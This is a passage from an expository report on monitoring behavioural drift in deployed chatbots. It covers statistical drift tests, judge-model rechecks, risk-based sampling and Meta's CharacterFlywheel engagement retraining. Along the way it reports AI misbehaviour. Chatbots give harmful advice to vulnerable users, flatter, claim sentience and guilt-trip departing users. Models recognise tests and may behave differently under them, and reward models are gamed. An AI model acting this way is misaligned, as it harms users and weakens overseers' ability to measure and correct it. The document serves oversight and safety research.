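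| Week | Rate | z against last week | z against the baseline | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15% | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.30% | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2.45% | 0.3 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 2.60% | 0.3 | 1.92 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 2.75% | 0.3 | 2.40 | 4.71 |
| 6 | 2.90% | 0.3 | 2.87 | 7.08 |

The alarm comes in week six, at a rate of 2.9%. Chance could bring it forward or delay it.

SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, uses 0.5 and 5 as its default settings for the cumulative sum. With these settings and no drift, the average wait for a false alarm is about 940 weeks, or 18 years, by a standard approximation. A test applied to each week separately would need a threshold of about z = 3.1 to produce false alarms as rarely. If the rate jumped to 2.3% and stayed there, that test would take a year on average to detect the change, and the cumulative sum would take about ten weeks.

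The baseline has to be more precise than the weekly figures. An operator who estimates it from a single week could easily be wrong by 0.31 points. If the estimate is too low by that much, every later z will be too high by 1, and a false alarm will follow in about ten weeks. If the baseline uses 20 weeks of outputs, a typical error would still leave about three years between false alarms.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest monitors daily how often users see posts that break its rules. The system alerts staff when the weekly rate shifts by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. On its own, such an alert could miss a slow rise, as can a rollback rule that compares each version with the previous one.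 Pinterest also plots the long-term trend, where staff could see such a rise.

### False alarms

Many teams test for drift every time a new score arrives. A 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the team runs it once. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) ran such a test repeatedly on simulated streams with no drift, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets part of it, at fair odds, that scores have moved from the baseline. If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone checks. The betting test raised false alarms in 3% of streams. A method closely related to the cumulative sum, tuned to allow about 10%, raised them in 8% or fewer. But that method detected a subtle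 change in the judge in only 8% of streams of chatbot answers, compared with 97% for the betting test. The cumulative sum is easier to calculate and explain, but an operator that needs a firm limit on false alarms should consider the betting test.

Monitoring more measures also produces more false alarms. An operator who tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level every week has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each week. With 20 cumulative sums, false alarms would come about once a year, compared with once every 18 years for a single sum. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 restores the longer interval, and in the earlier example it delays the real alarm only from week six to week seven.

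Sample size is the harder problem. Dividing 2,000 outputs among 20 topics leaves 100 for each, of which about two would be extreme. Pooling the topics is risky because, in Li's tests, a pooled monitor never detected a mild drift that affected only one topic. An operator who wants a separate alarm for each topic has to score more outputs or check the smaller topics less often.

### Rechecking the judge

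A judge model can change when its supplier updates it or when someone edits its instructions. To detect this, Li had the judge repeatedly rescore 200 old texts that people had already rated. Because the texts stay the same, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge rather than the monitored system.

Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescoring one old text for every five live outputs revealed the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. When Li used 50 old texts and rescored one for every 20 live outputs, the change was detected in only 7% of runs.

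A stricter judge is more dangerous because it makes a healthy system look worse. When Li told the judge to grade more harshly, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. It did this by waiting for up to 300 more outputs before attributing the change to the system.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when the material it scores changes. The old texts can't reveal every such problem, since a new slang insult, for example, won't appear in texts from last year. People therefore need to label fresh outputs as well. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), human raters labelled about 300 outputs each week, and the judge had to match their majority view about as well as individual raters did. The standard was looser in weeks when the raters disagreed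 more, so that hard cases didn't count against the judge.

Repeatedly using one judge to choose updates might also favour versions that exploit its quirks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested a mild form of this by having a model revise 40 items over six rounds of feedback from a judge. The items improved by 0.3 standard deviations, with no clear sign that the improvement was specific to that judge. Months of training against a judge would be a much harder test. If a reward model also supplies the training signal, the operator can check whether its scores diverge from those of a second reward model.

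### Harm to a few users

Suppose a chatbot starts giving harmful advice in half its conversations with 2% of users, as the simulated therapy chatbot learned to do with gullible users. If all users chat equally often, the overall rate of harmful conversations rises by one percentage point. As in a staged release, the operator needs a random sample of about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one new case.

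Those conversations should come from different users. With ten conversations from each of 30 users, there is a 55% chance that the sample includes none of the affected people.

With the earlier baseline of 2% and 2,000 outputs a week, a sudden one-percentage-point rise would trigger the cumulative sum alarm in the second week. The alarm wouldn't show that the harm was concentrated in a few people. If only 0.2% of users were affected, z would average 0.3, less than the 0.5 that the test subtracts every week, and an alarm would take almost two years on average.

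Sampling by risk group makes such harm easier to find. Suppose the operator can identify a group, perhaps by very long conversations or signs of distress, that contains a tenth of all users but four fifths of those affected. In this group, 8% of conversations involve the harm, compared with 0.22% among everyone else. Sampling 36 conversations from the group is then enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

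| Sample of 1,000 conversations | Expected harmful conversations | Error in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 0.31 points |
| 500 from the risk group, 500 from everyone else | 41 | 0.22 points |

To calculate the overall rate from the second sample, the operator weights each group's rate by its share of all conversations: 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.22% = 1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 4.1%. The operator still has to sample everyone else, because the next kind of harm may affect people nobody had thought vulnerable.

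Pinterest does something similar with individual posts. Its system is more likely to sample a post that many people saw or that an automated model scores as risky, then corrects for this when calculating the rate. Using risk scores as well as views made the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as large as using views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, less accurate risk scores made the estimates noisier but not biased. Relying too heavily on the scores made the estimates much noisier, because a few heavily weighted posts dominated the result.

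A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Operators need user complaints and targeted tests to find failures that rare.

### Calibrating a drift test

When a monitor finds no drift, the operator needs to know how much it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) proposed a way to find out. Disposition drift is a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting human oversight. The main test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require. Another model classified the answers.

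Kaplan first asked each version every question twice. Any difference between two samples from the same version is noise, and it was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training copies of two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of answers that were subtly harmful varied from copy to copy. The table shows the drop in acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

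| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Qwen can write out reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, the test detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but the same weights with reasoning off showed drift that grew steadily with the harmful share. In a separate run with 75% harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) cut the drift from 21 points to 5. The model didn't seem to be hiding bad intentions, since its reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so an operator should test both settings.

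The smallest drift the test could reliably detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in the other two cases. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. In an earlier trial, the average score across seven dispositions barely moved while the self-interest score fell by 18 points.

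Kaplan's results come from two small models trained on different doses of deliberately bad advice, usually with one training run per dose. They don't show that an engagement reward would have the same effect, but an operator can use the same method to test a monitor meant to detect flattery. The operator would train copies of its model on data with known shares of flattering answers and find the smallest share that the monitor detects.

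### News, new users and models that recognise tests

An election or a war can double the share of political questions in a week, so the rate of partisan answers may rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Giving the same questions to the frozen version reveals most of this effect, but that version may answer oddly if it has no information about the event. Comparing the two versions on older political questions as a separate group avoids that problem. Changes to settings matter as well as new versions. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI was also editing the models' instructions.

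A changing user base can look like drift too. Suppose 80% of users are moderates and 20% are partisans, and 1% of outputs to moderates are extreme, compared with 6% of outputs to partisans. The overall rate is 2%. If half the moderates leave, it rises to 2.7%, although the rate within each group has not changed. Weighting the groups by their original shares brings the overall rate back to 2%.

Drift may be the reason the moderates left, which the operator can check by comparing departures in the holdout group with those among users who receive the updates. If moderates leave the holdout group more slowly, the updates are probably driving them away. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) warns that when one kind of user leaves faster than another, an update can look good in a short A/B test and still do long-term damage.

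A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues showed conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 99–100% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and in Kaplan's experiment, drift was as large on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. But an operator can reduce the risk with little effort by drawing the fixed prompts from real conversations, with personal details removed.

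### What outsiders can detect

Researchers without company data can detect large changes by repeating the same test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in the version of ChatGPT-5 offered to developers. When the researchers tested the model of the same name in October, they found roughly the reverse. The comparison covers only 14 opening messages, and outsiders couldn't tell what OpenAI had changed.

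Test results also depend on which version of a system is tested. The developer version of GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour as the ChatGPT app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Tests are much easier to automate through developer access, but they may not show what the public receives.

Outsiders can also replay public conversations through a model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. The estimates differed from the true rates by a factor of about three on average, and the errors were far larger for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. With that accuracy, outsiders could notice a tenfold increase but could not establish a rise from 2% to 3%. Companies retire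 old models, so outsiders who want to measure drift later have to save the models' answers now.

Rare harm in long private conversations is the hardest to measure from outside the company. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and did so much more often in longer conversations. Because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed, the logs can suggest what to monitor but not how often it happens, which only the company can calculate.

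## A social chatbot followed through fifteen versions

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* contains part of the internal record that outsiders usually lack. It follows a chatbot that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Meta produced fifteen versions, about one a month, with the stated aim of increasing engagement. It tested the first seven (V1 to V7) mainly in-house, opened the product to the public in July 2024, and then released eight more (V8 to V15).

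### One cycle, from live conversations to release

Each cycle starts with users' conversations with the current version. Software discards those that fail privacy or safety checks, thins out near-duplicates and limits each character to 3% of the data. Annotators then rank pairs of answers by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.

Two reward models are trained on the rankings, one that scores each answer alone and one that compares two answers. Other models predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes.

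Meta trains each new version from the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, so drift can pass between versions through the data and the reward models. The new version first learns from example answers, including the best-scoring of several candidates for each live prompt. A second stage makes small fixes to safety and style. Reinforcement learning then trains the version to score higher on the single-answer reward model. This stage rewards only the next answer in an existing conversation, so training never tests where that answer would lead the user.

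The reference model for the KL penalty is a moving average of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so it still moves, but slowly. If the model being trained always sits 0.2 standard deviations beyond the reference, and each new checkpoint counts for a tenth of the average, the reference moves 0.02 standard deviations per checkpoint, or a full standard deviation after 50. Meta doesn't say whether the average restarts with each version.

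The developers then run the candidate models on standard benchmarks, use the reward models to compare them with the previous version, and check for faults such as needless refusals. The best candidate goes into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. After release, its conversations provide data for the next cycle.

Annotators supply most of the reward, but engagement also influences how Meta trains the chatbot. In one A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% deeper engagement than the same training on older prompts. Meta therefore favours training methods that keep people chatting, even when the reward doesn't include user reactions.

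### What counted as engagement

*Breadth* is the share of days on which a user engaged with the product, averaged over everyone in the group. *Depth* is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, over the week among users who were active at all.

Depth can rise simply because light users leave. Suppose 60 users send ten messages a week and 40 send two, an average of 6.8. If half the light users quit, the average rises by 18% to 8.0, although nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, so operators need to look at both measures together.

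The table gives each version's change against the version then in production, with 95% intervals. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's, so 50% means the two versions tied.

| Version | Breadth, % | Depth, % | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
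| V9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

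Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but only V10, V11, V13 and V14 did so by statistically significant amounts. Meta reports that seven versions improved both, but the seven that improved breadth were not the same seven that improved depth. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, also came from different versions.

Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. V9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as V9's entire gain. In V10, pictures that the chatbot added unprompted were the main source of improvement. Part of V13's 19.4% gain may also have only made up for V12's loss. If Meta compared V13 with V12, the gain over V11 was closer to 16%.

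### The failure of version 12

V12, released in November 2024, had a very high reward-model win rate on user traffic and a poor one on internal traffic, which comes from contractors, researchers and content specialists who test the chatbot. Meta's text describes the two win rates as results on different traffic, while a caption attributes them to reward models trained on different traffic. Either way, the win rates differed by 27 percentage points, and users' response to V12 was more in line with the lower one.

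Meta's explanation is overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning had pushed V12 toward answers that the reward model overrated. The company's accuracy tests make this plausible. A reward model trained on data up to 18 November, a week before V12's release, picked the annotators' preferred answer in only 55% of later comparisons from interactive chats, where guessing would score 50%. The next reward model, which was also trained on the new data, scored 67%.

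The side-by-side model, a second reward model with a different design, did not catch the problem either. It also ranked V12 higher on user traffic, 66.8% of the time. An operator who wants an independent check should train the second model on data from different people and conversations, as well as giving it a different design.

Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning. It capped the win rate at 65%, with a target of 60%, to limit how far one update can follow the reward model. Meta reports that V13 to V15 stayed within the cap, but V14 reached 68.1% on user traffic. A strict cap would have blocked V14 and V11, two of the most successful versions.

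The gap was the better warning sign. V12's gap was 27 points, and the next largest was V14's, at 11. V8 and V12 were also the only versions with an internal win rate below 50%, and the only ones that failed to improve both measures. But eight versions are too few to establish a rule, especially one chosen after seeing the results.

Both warnings also concern only whether the reward model still predicts what people find engaging. If users and testers enjoy flattery, a more flattering version could raise win rates and engagement, and neither warning would appear.

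Meta also blames V12 for a spike in emoji, but its published figures don't show one. The share of answers containing emoji was 20.2% in V10, 15.9% in V11 and 16.7% in V12. The 238.5% increase that the text gives for emoji is the increase in answers containing lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%. V12 may still have put more emoji into each answer or used more with the public, since Meta measured only the share of answers containing emoji, and only on internal prompts.

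### Why users' reactions stayed out of reinforcement learning

Meta's researchers found four biases in models that predict users' reactions. The first is the bias toward flattering goodbyes described earlier.

Users also tend to react late, skipping the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and giving it to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over questions. This fits Han and colleagues' test, in which the chatbot asked half as many follow-up questions when it was rewarded for hearts.

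The third bias comes from differences between uses. If romantic role-play gets a higher ratio of positive to negative reactions than image requests do, a model can predict reactions by recognising romance, regardless of the answer's quality. The fourth comes from mood, since a user who was already happy may reward a mediocre reply. As a result, the model gives too much weight to the sentiment of earlier messages.

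Because of these biases, Meta does not use predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. But it still uses the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of another message as extra scores when choosing example answers for training. This limits the influence of the predictions but doesn't remove it, since training on answers chosen for predicted approval also makes similar answers more common. These scores also would not have shown that V12 was a problem, because they trended upward from V7 through V12.

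Other companies' signals are just as ambiguous. Many companion apps let users regenerate an answer. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that users of the company's role-play app Talkie do this mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to get the moment exactly as they want it. A reward model trained to treat regeneration as a complaint might therefore learn to penalize dramatic scenes.

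The continuation signal has a further risk, because a provocation can also get a reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using public conversations from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. They trained classifiers to predict different reactions, generated 20 candidate answers to each message and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-3.5 then labelled the chosen answers.

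| Signal used to choose answers | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 answers per row. With so few answers, the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be chance, but the difference between 24.5% and 8.5% is far too large to be. The choice of signal therefore changed which way the answers moved. Human judges also preferred the joy-based answers to the original chatbot's, but rated the answers chosen to get any reply no better than the original's. Pang and colleagues selected answers once and didn't retrain the chatbot on new reactions, so the rates might have risen or fallen over further rounds.

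### Whether the process corrects itself

Meta describes its process as self-correcting, meaning that bad changes in one version tend to disappear within the next few. Its figures for all fifteen versions support this for some measures but not others.

| Measure | First figure | Highest figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals, internal prompts | 19.6% (V1) | 29.0% (V5) | 14.6% (V15) |
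| Long, unformatted answers | 12.2% (V5) | 12.2% (V5) | 0.9% (V14) |
| Answers containing lists | 3.9% (V2) | 13.2% (V14) | 13.2% (V15) |
| Score on a coding benchmark, MBPP | 65.2% (V2) | 70.0% (V8) | 55.8% (V14) |
| Answers with positive sentiment | 47.3% (V1) | 63.0% (V8) | 63.0% (V8) |

Refusals and unformatted answers improved after early problems, but lists became more common. The MBPP score fell, although the score on another coding benchmark, HumanEval, rose from 63.4% in V2 to 76.2% in V14. The improvements came from staff who noticed faults and changed the annotation guidelines or the training data. Meta acknowledges that the process depends on close monitoring. If nobody measures a fault, staff can't correct it this way, and the reward could keep strengthening it.

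Positive sentiment is the closest thing in the record to a measure of flattery. The share of positive replies rose by a third, or 15.7 percentage points, which Meta presents as an improvement. This is certainly drift, but whether it did harm depends on what users had just written. A cheerful reply counts as positive whether the user shared good news or a plan to stop their medication. Meta could have told these cases apart by separately scoring replies to prompts where a warm answer would be wrong.

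The cause is uncertain too. In Han and colleagues' A/B test, rewarding hearts made the chatbot's tone more positive than an otherwise identical version's, so a reward for pleasing people can have this effect. But most of the rise in CharacterFlywheel came before the public launch, when in-house testers and annotators supplied most of the feedback. The largest jump, from 55.6% to 63.0%, came with V8, the first release after the launch. Meta published no later figures, so outsiders can't tell whether sentiment levelled off or kept rising as Meta retrained the chatbot on public conversations.

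### What a week of engagement data can miss

The published results don't measure sycophancy, emotional dependence, or how extreme the chatbot's answers were, politically or otherwise. Meta describes safety classifiers, attempts by testers to provoke harmful answers, and human review, but it doesn't report a rate of unsafe answers for the fifteen versions. A chatbot could have become much more flattering or possessive without changing any of the published figures, except perhaps sentiment.

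Common Sense Media (2025) assessed the risks of Meta AI, including versions that act as companions, and found that the chatbots regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real and readily promoted self-harm and eating disorders. The assessment came five months after V15 and isn't tied to a particular version, so it can't show that retraining caused these faults. But it covers harms that Meta's engagement and style measures would miss.

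Companion apps can also prolong conversations in ways that users resent. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o pose as users who chatted with six popular apps, including Replika and Chai, and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative tactic, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app.

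The audit didn't cover Meta's characters, but those extra replies would count as a success in a seven-day test of messages sent, which would end too soon to show whether the users left a month later. Meta publishes a curve of total engagement rising over the months after launch, but cautions that model updates don't explain all of the rise. Without a long-term holdout group, nobody can say how much of it the updates explain, or whether the weekly gains lasted.

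An older experiment shows how far short-term and long-term engagement can diverge. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' reactions to chatbots on Chai, a companion app. For each reply, the chatbot wrote four candidates, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers assigned new users to different reward models, or to none, and followed them for 30 days.

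| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't regenerate the answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one rewarded for keeping conversations going produced the largest increase in their length. A company choosing by that measure would have picked this version, even though it improved retention the least and so lost the most users. In other tests, with more data and different settings, conversations lengthened by up to 70%.

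Chai's researchers, like Meta's, published no measure of whether the chosen answers were more manipulative or extreme. People may stay with an app because they depend on it. Chai's researchers also left the language model's weights unchanged, but planned to alternate between retraining the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations. CharacterFlywheel did a version of this at Meta, but its controlled tests lasted a week instead of a month.
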